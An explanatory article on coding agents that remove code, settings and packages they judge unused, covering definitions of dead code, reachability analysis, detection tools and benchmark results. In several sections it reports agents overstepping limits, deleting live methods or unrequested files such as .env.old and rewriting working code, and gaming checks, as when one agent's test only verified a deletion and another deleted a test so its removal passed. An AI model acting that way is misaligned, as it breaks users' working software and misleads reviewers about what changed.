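# AI Agents Removing Code, Configuration and Dependencies They Judge Unused

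## What it means for code, a setting or a package to be unused

Software projects accumulate parts that are no longer needed, such as functions that a newer version has replaced, packages installed for an experiment, and switches left over from a launch that ended years ago. Removing them is ordinary maintenance, which programmers have long done by hand or with search tools and can now give to a coding agent. Whoever removes a part must first decide that it is unused, but "unused" can mean several things, and most of them are hard to confirm.

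A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, and receives the results, repeating these steps until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, SWE-agent, Devin and GitHub Copilot as examples. An agent normally works in a repository, which holds a project's files and their earlier versions. Its work usually reaches the project as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that developers review before merging. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 128,018 active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found traces of agent use in 22% to 29% of them as of February 2026.

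Besides a project's own functions, an agent may remove dependencies, feature flags and configuration. A dependency is an external package that the project installs, such as a library for reading spreadsheets. It is direct if the project declares it and transitive if another package brings it in. Mens and Decan (2024) note in *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* that most packages with dependencies have few direct ones and many transitive ones. A feature flag is a switch, usually set outside the code, that selects between code paths while the program runs. A shop can use one to show a new checkout page to some customers and the old page to the rest. Configuration is the wider class of settings, such as addresses, passwords and limits. Programs read these from files or from environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

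### Four meanings of "unused"

Code is unreachable when no path leads to it from any entry point, meaning a place where execution starts from outside, such as a main function, a web route or a scheduled job. The simplest case is a line after a return statement. Romano, Vendome and colleagues give a subtler example in *A Multi-Study Investigation Into Dead Code*, taken from LaTeXDraw, a drawing editor written in Java. Its class for dots has two rescaling methods, and the source contains calls that seem to lead to them, because rescaling a container of shapes also rescales each shape inside. But the editor never allows a dot in such a container, so no run of the program can reach the two methods, even though a text search would find apparent callers for both.

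Other code is reachable but never runs while it is being observed. In *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, Eder, Junker and colleagues recorded for more than two years which methods ran in a business system at the reinsurance company Munich Re. A quarter of the methods never ran, including some that handled errors that had not occurred. In *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?*, Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues (2019) define unused code as code that does not execute in production within a certain time span. They point out that recovery and migration code is useful even when it does not run.

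Third, code can run without having any effect. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short Python function that computes a value called s3 and should later store it. The programmer has accidentally put quotation marks around the name, so the function stores the text "s3" and the computed value is never used. Deleting the computation would make the function tidier but hide the mistake.

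Finally, an item may no longer be wanted. Haas and colleagues call code unnecessary when no stakeholder of the project has an interest in it, whether or not it has any of the other three properties. A new feature that nobody has connected yet is unreachable but still wanted. Of the code that developers confirmed as unnecessary in the study's interviews, 29% was still reachable, and a conventional dead-code detector had found only 32%.

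The Munich Re study shows that code that never runs may still be wanted. Eder and colleagues reviewed 27 methods with a developer of the system. Someone had modified each method during the study period, but none had ever run. Nine were unnecessary, and four more no longer existed because someone had deleted or moved them. Developers' main reasons for working on idle code included exception handling, interfaces that the program had to implement, testing and future use. The sample is small and covers only methods that someone was still editing, so the proportion may not hold for idle code in general. The most instructive findings were bugs, such as an idle method that needed to be connected. It was supposed to validate a data set, but nothing called it, so inconsistent data could enter the database.

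"Dead code", the usual technical term, has more than one meaning. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2022), in *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, compare the definitions in two standards for critical software. MISRA C:2012, a set of coding rules for the C language, defines dead code as an operation that executes but whose removal would not affect the program's behaviour, and it explicitly excludes unreachable code. DO-178C, the aerospace standard, defines it as code that exists because of a development error and cannot execute in any operational configuration. Readers of the two standards would therefore delete different lines if told to remove the dead code. In its broad sense, the term covers both code that never runs and code whose result nothing uses. The opposite is live code. A package or a setting is also live if something still uses it, even if that use isn't visible in the source.

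### Showing use and showing non-use

One instance is enough to show that an item is in use: a call in a log, an import in a file, a customer who opens the page. The claim that an item is unused covers every possible user in every circumstance. Write R(u, c, x) for "user u relies on item x in circumstance c". Then

- x is used if ∃u ∃c R(u, c, x), that is, if at least one such case exists;
- x is unused if ∀u ∀c ¬R(u, c, x), that is, if no such case exists anywhere.

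The same imbalance appears inside a single program, where computability theory makes it exact. Bagnara and colleagues explain that running a program on a given input can show that it stops but never that it doesn't, because a program that is still running may stop later. Whether execution ever reaches a particular line is the same kind of question. If the line is placed where the program would end, a procedure that could always tell whether the line runs could also always tell whether the program stops, and no such procedure can exist. In practice the question is harder still, because "unused" has to hold for all inputs, and there are typically infinitely many.

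This result rules out a general method, but proof is still possible in particular cases. Static analysis, which draws conclusions about a program from its text without running it, can establish that the program never calls a function by name and never takes its address. Even then, Bagnara and colleagues add, a person may have to list the functions that only assembly code or a hardware interrupt calls. To prove that a program contains no unreachable code, they require tests of the whole system that execute every statement. Tests of single functions do not count, since a test can call a function that the system never calls. They see no practical way to prove that a program is free of code without effect, because someone would have to compare the program, on every input, with every version of itself that lacks some combination of operations.

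All of that concerns users inside the program, but a script on a server, a project in another repository or an accountant who opens a report in January is also a user. An analysis confined to the repository cannot rule out such users. Eder and colleagues likewise start from the premise that the value of code depends on its context, because whether code is still necessary depends on what it does for its users.

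Not every reference amounts to a use. In a post on Google's testing blog about the company's automatic deletion system, Norman describes libraries that no program runs but whose tests run regularly. If Google counted a test run as a use, the system would never delete these libraries, even though the tests exist only to check them. A log entry proves use only on the day of the entry. Whether something is judged used or unused therefore depends on what the person or tool counts as a use, and a judgment of "unused" applies only to the places and the period that someone searched.

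### Two kinds of mistake

For a detector, a "positive" is a report that something is unused. A false positive is therefore a live item that someone judges unused, and a false negative is an unused item that someone wrongly keeps.

A tool that must answer yes or no to an undecidable question will sometimes raise false alarms, miss real cases, or both. For checking rules in safety-related software, Bagnara and colleagues accept tools that raise false alarms and reject tools that miss violations, because a false alarm only requires a developer to take a second look. The preference reverses when an agent deletes whatever is flagged, because nobody takes that second look and a false alarm removes a working feature.

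Agents sometimes delete code that is still needed and sometimes keep code that should go. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put code that developers had once deleted back into newer versions of 34 Python projects, causing tests that had passed to fail, and asked seven models to clean up. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully resolved 23% of the 200 tasks. In one run, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still required. The test it wrote passed because it checked only that the method was gone, but an existing test that called the method failed. In another run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept an old method that it should have removed and wrote a second method to support it.

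The two errors differ in how much harm they do and when. A false negative leaves an unused item that developers must still read, build and update, but anyone can remove it later. A false positive removes an item that is still in use, and the failure appears only when someone next needs it. If an agent deletes a login function, users complain within minutes, but if it deletes a year-end routine, nothing fails until the end of the year, after months of further changes. The deleted text is easy to restore from the repository's history, but restoring it does not recover failed orders or undo a missed deadline.

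### Why people remove unused items

The reason to risk deleting unused items is that keeping them takes work, especially when a change touches the whole code base. Haas and colleagues recall a team that moved its software to a new database and had to examine by hand every query that selected columns generically. Unused queries took as much effort as the rest. The amount of extra work varies. At Munich Re, changes to code that never ran made up 7.6% of all changes, and Eder and colleagues estimate that about half of those were needless, or 3.6% of the total. They did not consider this a severe problem, but expected higher figures where developers know their system less well. Norman reports an estimate that automatic deletion at Google has returned tens of times what was invested in it, though few organisations maintain billions of lines in one repository.

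Unused packages also take up machine time. Projects commonly rebuild and rerun their tests whenever a dependency changes, and Mens and Decan cite a study of 1,487 JavaScript projects in which unused dependencies accounted for more than 55% of the build time for dependency updates. Code that ships with a program but never runs is also a security risk because, as Bagnara and colleagues note, an attacker could use another vulnerability to reach it.

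Unused code can also confuse later readers. A newcomer who has to change how LaTeXDraw scales a dot would probably search for "dot" and "scale", find the two unreachable methods, edit them, and then wonder why the program behaves as before. Romano and colleagues observe that connecting the methods to the program would not help, because they are faulty and move the dot instead of scaling it. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) reviews earlier experiments in which dead code made programs harder to understand, but harmed maintainability only when developers worked on code they did not know. Dead code can affect language models as well. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which inserting it lowered models' accuracy at finding vulnerabilities by up to 12.7%, though those models are now several generations old.

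A false negative is occasionally ruinous. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* recounts that the trading firm Knight Capital stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 without deleting or deactivating it, so a flag could still trigger it. In late July 2012, the firm made an error while deploying new code to the same order router. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, certain orders triggered the old function when the market opened on August 1, and in 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while attempting to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million. This shows that keeping an item also carries risks, but the sum is a poor guide to what dead code ordinarily costs, because the loss required the faulty deployment as well as the old code.

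### An order-processing service

In a hypothetical example, a service takes orders for an online shop, charges customers and prepares invoices. A developer asks a coding agent to remove whatever the service no longer uses. The agent searches the service's source files for the usual forms of use, which are function calls, package imports, and lines that read a setting or switch it on. It finds none of these for six items.

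- (a) An export function writes orders to a spreadsheet. Outside its own definition, its name occurs only as a string in a routing table, the list that matches web addresses to functions.
- (b) A database driver, a package through which a program communicates with one make of database, is among the declared dependencies. No file imports it.
- (c) An old checkout path sits behind a feature flag. The code runs only if the flag selects it, and nothing in the repository sets the flag that way.
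- (d) An invoice helper formats invoice numbers. No file in the service imports it, but a file in another repository does.
- (e) An environment variable sets the number of worker processes. Only the script that starts the service in production reads it, and that script is not among the service's source files.
- (f) A tax report adds up the sales tax for the authorities. It runs once a year, and no other function calls it.

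The agent's search returns nothing for any of the six, just as it would for an item that nobody uses.

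## When agents remove things and what the records show

A coding agent may delete code because someone asks for a cleanup, as the shop's developer did, or because a standing instruction calls for removal on a schedule or whenever the occasion arises. It may also delete something unasked while working on another task. These triggers differ in how clearly anyone has stated what to remove and in whether anyone reviewing the changes expects a deletion.

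### Requests to clean up

A request to remove dead code doesn't specify which directories the agent should search, whose calls count as use or how much proof it needs. In *Delete Dead Code Devin Prompt*, the GitHub user jayhack (2025) asks the agent Devin to delete all dead code, meaning anything "not used elsewhere in the codebase". The prompt allows for "many exceptions", such as tests and API endpoints, the addresses at which other programs contact a service. Under jayhack's definition, the agent would delete the invoice helper (d), because its only caller is in a different repository. It might keep the export function (a) if it recognised the function as an endpoint. Its decision on the yearly tax report (f) would depend on whether it counted the report among the exceptions jayhack didn't name.

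The community prompt *Universal Janitor* is broader still. It covers unused dependencies as well as functions, variables and imports, under the motto "Deletion is the most powerful refactoring". The companies that make coding agents give more guarded advice. In *Refactor your codebase*, OpenAI recommends small passes. Before each pass, its agent Codex should describe the current behaviour and name a check that would show whether it has changed. Codex should also keep public APIs stable. But the guide also lists old flags and "compatibility shims that are no longer needed" for removal. A compatibility shim is code kept for older callers, which are often outside the repository, where Codex can't see whether they still exist.

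GitHub's *Cleanup specialist*, a sample profile for a Copilot agent, limits the agent to the file or directory the user names. If the user names none, the agent scans the entire codebase. The profile requires tests before and after every cleanup, but it lists only tools for reading, searching and editing, and none for running them.

Telling an agent which files contain obsolete code may help it, though not reliably. Yuan and colleagues repeated 40 of their cleanup tasks with three models, this time giving them the paths of those files. The share of tasks resolved rose from 15% to 27.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 10% to 12.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, but fell from 20% to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The changes for Qwen and DeepSeek are a difference of one task each.

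Even one project can have conflicting rules about whether to keep functions that only tests call. Developers of gh-aw, a GitHub project for running agents as automated workflows, look for dead functions with a program called deadcode, which traces calls from the production entry points. The pull request *Add daily dead code removal workflow* (2026) set up an agent to delete the functions that deadcode flags, even if tests still call them. Under the project's *Dead Code Removal Guide*, however, developers should keep any function with a caller in the tests. When the project examined the 76 functions that deadcode still flagged after several rounds of removal, 69 had direct callers in tests, so the choice of rule determines whether most of them are deleted.

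Prompts also differ in the evidence they require before an agent removes something. oh-my-openagent, a community project, requires the agent to look up all references to an item with a language server, the program that lets an editor jump from a name to its uses. The project also counts references in tests as use. *Codex CLI for Dead Code Detection and Dependency Pruning* (2026) proposes a workflow in which a static analyser supplies the candidates and Codex sorts them into those it can remove and those a person needs to review.

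### Standing instructions and scheduled jobs

The maker of a product places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that most users never see, before every conversation. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a copy that a user captured on 9 December 2025, contains the line "If something is unused, delete it completely." In context, the line is mainly about leftovers from the agent's own edits, such as a variable it renames instead of removing, or a comment saying that code used to be there. The same prompt discourages wider tidying: "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up." A natural reading is that the agent should leave neighbouring code alone but remove whatever its own change has made useless, although the word "something" doesn't limit deletion to that code.

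In a later captured copy, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, the command has become a permission, and the agent must now be certain: "If you are certain that something is unused, you can delete it completely." The sentence includes no standard for what would justify certainty. Neither copy is official. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), Anthropic does not publish the prompt, but users can see parts of it while the program runs. The two captures agree closely, so the wording is probably genuine.

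The system prompt's sentence about unused code may no longer apply to the newest models. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. He says early versions needed strong rules to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, while newer models can rely more on judgment. He does not say whether the sentence about unused code was kept.

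Developers can add standing instructions in a file such as AGENTS.md, which agents read when they start work in a repository. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what happens when these files go out of date. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, rewrote working code because the file described a different design, not because it mistook the code for unused code. In those runs it removed a median of 198 existing lines, and the projects' original tests failed in 17 of the 20 when the experimenters restored them. In one project, the agent followed the file and replaced a list of column types with plain strings, so the tests could no longer import the list. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this experiment, and neither did Codex CLI after the experimenters added one sentence of instruction.

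An agent that runs on a schedule can delete code repeatedly from a single instruction. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes prompts that run hourly, nightly or weekly, and OpenAI's *Automations* describes similar recurring tasks for Codex. The gh-aw agent, for example, runs every day. It takes up to ten functions flagged by deadcode, searches for callers, deletes the functions that pass its checks and opens a pull request. It is instructed to undo the changes if the build or tests fail.

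GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes the agent's hundredth run, on 27 May 2026. In 11.4 minutes, the agent removed one function, a convenience wrapper that GitHub says had no remaining callers. Tests still used the wrapper, but the agent deleted its test and rewrote another test file to work without it, which fits the rule that calls from tests don't count. Of five runs that week, GitHub classed two as normal, one as risky and one as a failure, and one was still in progress.

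GitHub considers the job well suited to an agent because building the program and running its checks gives clear pass-or-fail feedback. The people who review the pull request decide whether the code should go. This division of work is reliable only for uses that the build or the tests can reach. If the agent deleted the invoice helper, the order service would still build, and the reviewer would see a small, tidy change that passed every check. An automatic Copilot review of the workflow also warned that its text search for callers matches a function's own definition and any comment that mentions the function, so the agent might wrongly skip or delete functions.

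### Removals that nobody asked for

Agents remove less obsolete code when the instructions don't mention cleanup. When Yuan and colleagues asked only for a repair on the same 40 tasks, the share of obsolete code that the three models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, from between 50% and 70% when the instructions did mention cleanup. The models still removed some of it unasked, but they don't simply delete whatever looks old.

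Agents also make other changes that nobody requested. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined patches from 18 models on two sets of programming tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports, 61% of the extra edits were in test files and 21% were in code. On DeepSWE, the other set, 58% were in code. These figures group edits by the kind of content changed, so they don't show what share were deletions.

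*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared each repository before and after a run and recorded any file that had been deleted without a request. This happened in at most 0.5% of runs when agents had to write a missing function. It was much more common in tasks that already involved deleting or moving things, occurring in between 8% and 24% of runs across two agent programs and three models. In these tasks, an agent had to delete a named file, find and delete a file that didn't belong in its directory, or move a function from one file to another. The rates combine all three kinds of task, so they don't show how often agents picked the wrong file and how often they deleted one too many. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind those of late 2026.

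A vague request can produce the same result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave the same tidy-up prompt to Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and three of the four deleted .env.old, which its name suggests was an earlier copy of the project's environment settings. The experiment is about whether agents exceed their permission. An agent may not have permission to delete even an unused file, for instance because someone keeps it as a backup. The paper also explains why such behaviour is difficult to test. If the prompt lists what the agent may touch, the agent only has to follow the list, whereas in ordinary work it must infer the limits.

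### What agents' pull requests show

Studies of real projects draw largely on one dataset, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 116,211 GitHub repositories. A curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 of the more popular repositories, includes review comments and the changed lines. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) dates this subset to December 2024 through July 2025, so it describes agents that are more than a year old.

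Pham and Ghaleb compared agents' pull requests with 6,618 by people. Developers merged 76.8% of the closed agent requests and 82.8% of the human ones. New features made up 43% of the agents' work and bug fixes 24%, followed by documentation and tests. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing its behaviour, was not among the agents' four most common tasks, so it accounted for at most about 7%. Removal has no category of its own. The gh-aw agent labels its deletions "chore", a general label for maintenance, but another project could label the same change as refactoring.

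They also measured how long new code lasts. Later changes removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had introduced, after a median of three days, compared with 4.1% and 34 days for those that people had introduced. These figures do not show who removed the code or whether anything still needed it.

We also learn little about deletions from the reasons pull requests are rejected. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 pull requests from AIDev by hand. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicate or abandoned work, and 33.1% had no recorded reason. The study has no separate category for wrongful deletions.

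If such deletions occurred, some would be among the accepted pull requests, because reviewers can reject only the mistakes that someone notices. Of the 364 merged requests, 79.1% were merged without any visible round of feedback or correction. Reviewers may have read them closely and found nothing to change, but the record would look the same if a request had removed the yearly tax report, passed every test and been merged without anyone noticing.

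### How well the known cases are attested

To establish that an agent removed a live item because it thought the item was unused, a record has to show who deleted it, that something still needed it, and why it was deleted. The most publicised agent deletions involve databases, files or whole environments, such as the reported loss of production databases and their backups that Do and colleagues mention. These are different errors from misjudging whether code is in use.

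The gh-aw guide documents a closer case. During the tenth batch of removals, a person or an automated tool deleted renderTreeSimple, a function that helped draw tree diagrams in the terminal. The function was still called by a second version of the program, built for WebAssembly, a format that web browsers can run. The calling code compiles only for WebAssembly, and deadcode cannot analyse code restricted in this way. The deletion broke the WebAssembly build, and the developers repaired it by rewriting the caller to work without the function. The daily agent's rules include a check for this kind of caller.

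The table compares this case with two from experiments.

| Deleted item | Did an agent delete it? | Was it live? | Why it went | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method in a Python project (Yuan and colleagues) | Yes, Kimi K3 | Yes, an existing test called it | The agent took it for obsolete code | Strong, but one run in an artificial task |
| renderTreeSimple (*Dead Code Removal Guide*) | The guide names neither a person nor an agent | Yes, the WebAssembly build needed it | Whoever deleted it took it for dead code | Strong for the mistake, weak on who made it |
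| The list of column types (*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*) | Yes, Codex CLI | Yes, tests imported it | An outdated instruction file asked for strings instead | Strong, but for a different error |

### Controlled tests

No one appears to have measured, in a controlled test, how often agents mistake live items for unused ones and delete them. Such a test would include items that look unused but aren't, like the six in the order service, and count how many the agents remove. Existing benchmarks measure related abilities.

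*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) introduces CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks that each require deletions in at least three places in a single file. The tasks are the hardest cases from 79,074 real edits that only removed lines. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% of them. Deleting too much counts as a failure, but the request already covers everything that should go, so the model never has to identify what is unused.

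In a benchmark by Supermodel, a company that offers a code-analysis tool, agents identify dead code but do not delete it. Using ordinary text search, Claude Code with the older model Claude Sonnet 4 found 2 of 12 items that developers had removed from a web application, and flagged nothing that the developers had kept. The agent was cautious in this test, but Supermodel was testing its own product, and an agent that only lists dead code may behave differently from one that edits files.

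The benchmark by Yuan and colleagues comes closest, because its agents both choose what to delete and delete it. All seven models damaged working functions at least once. In 115 of the 1,400 runs, or about 8%, at least one test file that had passed before the cleanup failed afterwards. In 72 of those 115, the agent had also repaired at least one test file that was failing at the start, so the same patch can contain both useful and harmful deletions. The 8% may be higher than the rate at which agents wrongly judge code unused, because a clumsy edit can break a test without removing any live code. It may also be lower, because the tests detect only damage to the code they exercise. The tasks are also unusual because the obsolete code in every one made existing tests fail, while most dead code does no visible harm. The agents also didn't have the projects' earlier history, which a developer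 could consult to find out why code was there.

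## How tools and language models decide that code is unused

A coding agent can search a project for an item's name, run a program built to find dead code, or read the files and judge whether the item is used. Many dead-code programs use reachability analysis, which starts from the places where execution can begin and marks everything execution could reach from there.

### Reachability analysis

The standard procedure has four steps:

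1. List the entry points.
2. Build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Each link in the map, from a caller to a function it calls, is an edge.
3. Mark the entry points as live, then every function that a marked function calls, and continue until no new function gets a mark.
4. Report all unmarked functions as dead.

Suppose the order service consists of eight functions, and main is the only entry point.

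| Function | Calls | Verdict from the full graph | Verdict without the edge from main to export_orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| main | place_order, export_orders | live | live |
| place_order | format_date | live | live |
| export_orders | build_sheet | live | dead (wrong) |
| build_sheet | write_row | live | dead (wrong) |
| write_row | format_date | live | dead (wrong) |
| format_date | nothing | live | live |
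| old_discount | round_price | dead | dead |
| round_price | nothing | dead | dead |

The analysis starts at main and marks place_order and export_orders as reachable, then format_date and build_sheet, and finally write_row. It reports the remaining functions, old_discount and round_price, as unused. A tool that only looked for functions without callers would miss round_price, because old_discount still calls it.

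The last column shows the effect of one missing edge. As with item (a), main looks up export_orders in a routing table that contains its name as a string, and a tool that ignores the table draws no edge from main to export_orders. The whole export branch then looks dead, except for format_date, which place_order also calls. The tool reports five functions as dead, but three of them are live.

A missing entry point has the same effect. If a scheduler starts the yearly tax report (f) but nobody lists it as an entry point, the report looks dead, along with everything that only it calls. A spurious edge causes the opposite error. If the tool confuses old_discount with another function of the same name and draws an edge from place_order to old_discount, both old_discount and round_price stay in the project as false negatives.

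Adding edges or entry points can only increase the number of marked functions. A graph that contains every real call and every entry point therefore never produces a false positive, however many impossible calls it also contains. Specialists call such an analysis sound. But a graph with too many impossible calls reveals little dead code. In *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*, Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022) tested two variants of one analysis on small to-do-list applications. On the application built with React, a web framework, the more inclusive variant found nearly all the calls that happened at run time, but fewer than 5% of the calls it listed can really occur.

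The output does not show when an edge is missing. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) describes a Java program that computes the name of a class while running and then uses that class. OPAL, a Java analyser, misses the resulting call even with its most thorough settings, and does not warn the user. In an earlier test that the paper cites, OPAL resolved only 6 of 16 cases of this general kind. An agent that receives a list of unreachable methods therefore cannot tell from the list alone which entries are wrong.

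### The chance of missing every reference

An item with several references is safer than an item with one, because the analysis has to miss them all before it reports the item. Let m be the probability that the analysis misses any one reference, and k the number of references to a live item. If the misses are independent, the probability of wrongly judging the item unused is

P = m^k.

With m = 0.1, the chance of wrongly reporting a live item as unused is 10% if it has one reference, 1% if it has two and 0.1% if it has three. In a project with 1,000 live functions that each have one reference, the analysis would wrongly report about 100.

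The formula assumes that the analysis has already marked the callers as live. The risk of error grows with each call in a chain. The analysis marks write_row as live only if it finds all three edges on the path from main, so the probability of error is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Two separate paths lead to format_date, one with two edges and one with four. The analysis wrongly marks format_date as unused only if it misses at least one edge on each path. The probability of that is (1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9⁴), or about 6.5%, well above the 1% that the simple formula gives for two references.

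A value of 0.1 is realistic for a good analyser but low for many others. *Tai-e* (2022), which introduces a Java analysis framework of that name, checked several tools against the calls made when programs ran. The framework missed about 9% of these calls on average, and an older one, Doop, missed about 32%, partly because Doop did not use all the run-time information it received. In the JavaScript study, the more inclusive variant missed 24% of the calls and the less inclusive one missed 63%, even after Chakraborty and colleagues had improved both. At m = 0.24, the formula gives about 6% for an item with two references. The true miss rates may be higher, because a recorded run covers only part of a program. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) draws the same conclusion about its own count of missed methods.

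The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model. Chakraborty and colleagues traced 70% of the calls that the more inclusive variant missed to names that the program computes while running. In their example, a program stores a function under the name "MyPhone" and calls it by joining "My" and "Phone". An analyser that can't follow one such call to a function can't follow ten either, so the extra calls don't make it less likely to judge the function unused.

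The same happens when a framework makes every call to a function. Suppose that, with probability h, all references to an item go through a framework the analyser doesn't understand, and that otherwise the misses are independent. Then

P = h + (1 − h)m^k.

With h = 0.05 and m = 0.1, the probability is 14.5% for one reference and 6% for two. More references of the same kind can't bring it below 5%, but a reference of a different kind or an analyser that understands the framework can.

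One correction can also restore many edges when they are missing for the same reason. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 24% of the missed calls in the more inclusive variant involved standard library functions the analyser had no description of. Adding basic descriptions raised the share of calls it found by five percentage points, to 76%.

### Text search, linters and a model's reading

The simplest method is to search all files for a name. In the example, a search for "export_orders" would find the string in the routing table and avoid the call graph's mistake. The agent in the order service missed this string only because it didn't search for the bare name. But such a search also finds comments and calls from dead code, so round_price would look used. It also misses any name that a program assembles from parts, because the full name doesn't appear in the files.

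A linter is a program that checks source code for likely mistakes without running it. Vulture, a linter for Python, parses the files and reports names that the code defines but never uses. It does not trace calls from entry points, so on the eight functions it would report old_discount first, and round_price only in a second run after someone had deleted old_discount. Its documentation recommends running it again after each removal for this reason. Vulture also ignores where in the program a name applies, so it misses an unused function if anything else with the same name is in use.

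Vulture's documentation includes an example of a false positive. A short script calls a method named greet by looking it up with the string "greet", and Vulture reports the method as unused with 60% confidence. Vulture gives the same 60% to every function, class, method and variable it reports, 90% to every import, and 100% to unused arguments and unreachable code. The documentation calls the values below 100% very rough estimates, so an agent shouldn't read them as the measured probability that a particular item is unused.

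Knip, a tool for JavaScript and TypeScript, uses reachability for files instead of functions. It starts at the entry files, follows every import, and reports the files it didn't reach. It also reports exports (functions or values that a file offers to others) that no other file imports, and packages that no file imports. Knip's *Entry Files* explains that the tool takes its entry files from default locations, the project's scripts and package description, and plugins for particular frameworks.

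Because the results depend on these starting points, one missing entry file can lead to dozens of wrong reports. Knip's documentation therefore recommends dealing with unused files first, then exports, then packages. An agent that used another order could delete many live items before it found the common cause of the wrong reports. Knip's *Resolve reported issues* lists several such causes, including import paths that the program computes, files that don't exist until a build step generates them, and frameworks that automatically load every file in a folder. It recommends adding the missing entry file, since hiding an unexpected report doesn't fix its cause.

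In *Dead Code Shouldn’t Exist* (Dorfmeister, 2026), an engineer at the software company Sentry describes using Knip to delete 28,000 lines of code and discusses the need for caution in highly dynamic projects. The number of deleted lines doesn't measure Knip's accuracy, because it includes any lines that were deleted wrongly.

Go's stricter type rules allow a more careful analysis. *Finding unreachable functions with deadcode* (2023), from the Go project, gives an example with two types, Helloer and Goodbyer, each with a Greet method. The main function creates a Helloer and calls Greet on it through an interface, a description that both types satisfy. Based on the call alone, either method could be the target. The deadcode tool also records which types live code converts to an interface. It searches each function it marks as live for further calls and conversions until it finds no more. No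 live code creates a Goodbyer, so the tool reports Goodbyer's Greet method as unreachable.

When a Go program looks up methods while running, deadcode assumes that it may call any method of any type recorded in this way. It therefore leaves some dead functions unreported but, according to the Go team, does not report a function that such a call could reach. The guarantee doesn't cover functions that only assembly code calls, or functions that a compiler directive makes available under another name. It also applies only to the version of the program that the tool loads, which is why deadcode could flag the function that gh-aw's WebAssembly build still needed. Go's *deadcode* (2025) specifies that the analysis starts only from executable programs, so it doesn't cover other projects that import the code. For a function it treats as live, deadcode can print the chain of calls from main, which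 an agent can then check.

A language model has no fixed rule for what counts as a use. It may recognise from reading the files that a string in a routing table names a function, or that a framework loads a folder automatically, even if nobody has written a plugin for that framework. But it may overlook a reference in a file it has opened, and it can't take account of files it never opens.

| Method | What counts as a use | Live code it may report | Unused code it may keep |
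|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The name appears in a file | Functions whose names the program assembles | Functions that only comments or dead code mention |
| Vulture | Some code uses the name | Methods that the program looks up by a string | Functions that share a name with something in use |
| Knip | Imports connect the item to an entry file | Files that an unknown framework loads | Exports of entry files, which it skips by default |
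| Go deadcode | A chain of possible calls leads from main | Functions that only assembly code calls | Functions that a dynamic call could reach but never does |
| Model's reading | The model recognises a use | Items with uses in unopened files | Code that looks like part of a public interface |

### Combining the methods

*Codex CLI for Dead Code Detection and Dependency Pruning* describes a workflow that combines these methods. Codex checks the candidates reported by Knip, a linter, for uses that Knip may have missed, such as computed names and references in configuration files. It sorts the findings into those that are safe to remove, those that the program may use dynamically, and those that belong to a public interface, and gives a reason for each. It then removes the safe items in batches of ten files, runs the tests after each batch and reverts any batch that fails.

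In this arrangement, the linter checks the whole project and the model reviews only the items the linter flags. The model can therefore prevent the deletion of a live item flagged by mistake, but it cannot find unused items that the linter missed. If the linter flags a live item with probability p, and the model fails to correct that mistake with probability q, the agent deletes the item with probability pq, provided the two errors are independent. The model's review is valuable for the export function (a), because a model can read the routing table, but it adds almost nothing for the invoice helper (d), because neither the linter nor the model has access to the caller.

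The article gives no accuracy figures, and it warns that the agent can still miss paths that a program constructs while running. For Python, its setup runs Vulture with a minimum confidence of 80%. The article doesn't mention that, according to Vulture's table, this setting excludes every function, class, method and variable, so Codex would receive only unused imports, unused arguments and code that cannot run.

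### DCE-LLM

DCE-LLM also narrows down the candidates before a large language model judges them. Chen and colleagues presented it in 2025 as the first use of large language models to remove dead code. It works on short programs in three stages.

The first stage is a filter based on CodeBERT, a small language model for code. It classifies each program as normal, containing unused code or containing unreachable code, and passes only programs in the last two classes to the next stage.

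The second stage finds the suspicious lines by removing one line at a time and running the classifier again. If f(C) is the probability that the classifier gives to a class for program C, and C₋ᵢ is the program without line i, the line's score is

aᵢ = max(f(C) − f(C₋ᵢ), 0).

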